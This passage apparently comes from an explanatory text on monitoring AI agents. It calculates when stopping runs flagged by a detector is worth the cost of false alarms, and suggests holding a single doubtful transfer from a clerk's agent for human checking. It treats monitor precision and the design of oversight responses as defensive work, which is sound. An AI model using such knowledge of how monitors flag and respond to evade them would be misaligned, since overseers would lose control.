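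If a fraction *p* of alarms are real, stopping every flagged run is worthwhile when stopping a harmful run prevents, on average, more than (1 − *p*)/*p* times the cost of a wrongful stop. In the earlier illustration, *p* is 0.94% with the detector alone, so the ratio is about 105. If a wrongful stop costs a customer £50 in staff time, the average harmful run would have to cause more than about £5,300 in damage. After the second check, the threshold falls to about £58.

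That calculation supports stopping a large outgoing transfer on fairly weak evidence, because the transfer may be impossible to reverse. It gives much less support for suspending an entire account after one alarm. The operator can often take a smaller step, such as holding the doubtful action while the rest of the run continues. For the clerk's agent, that would mean holding one draft until nine, when the clerk can phone the packaging firm and ask whether it has changed banks.
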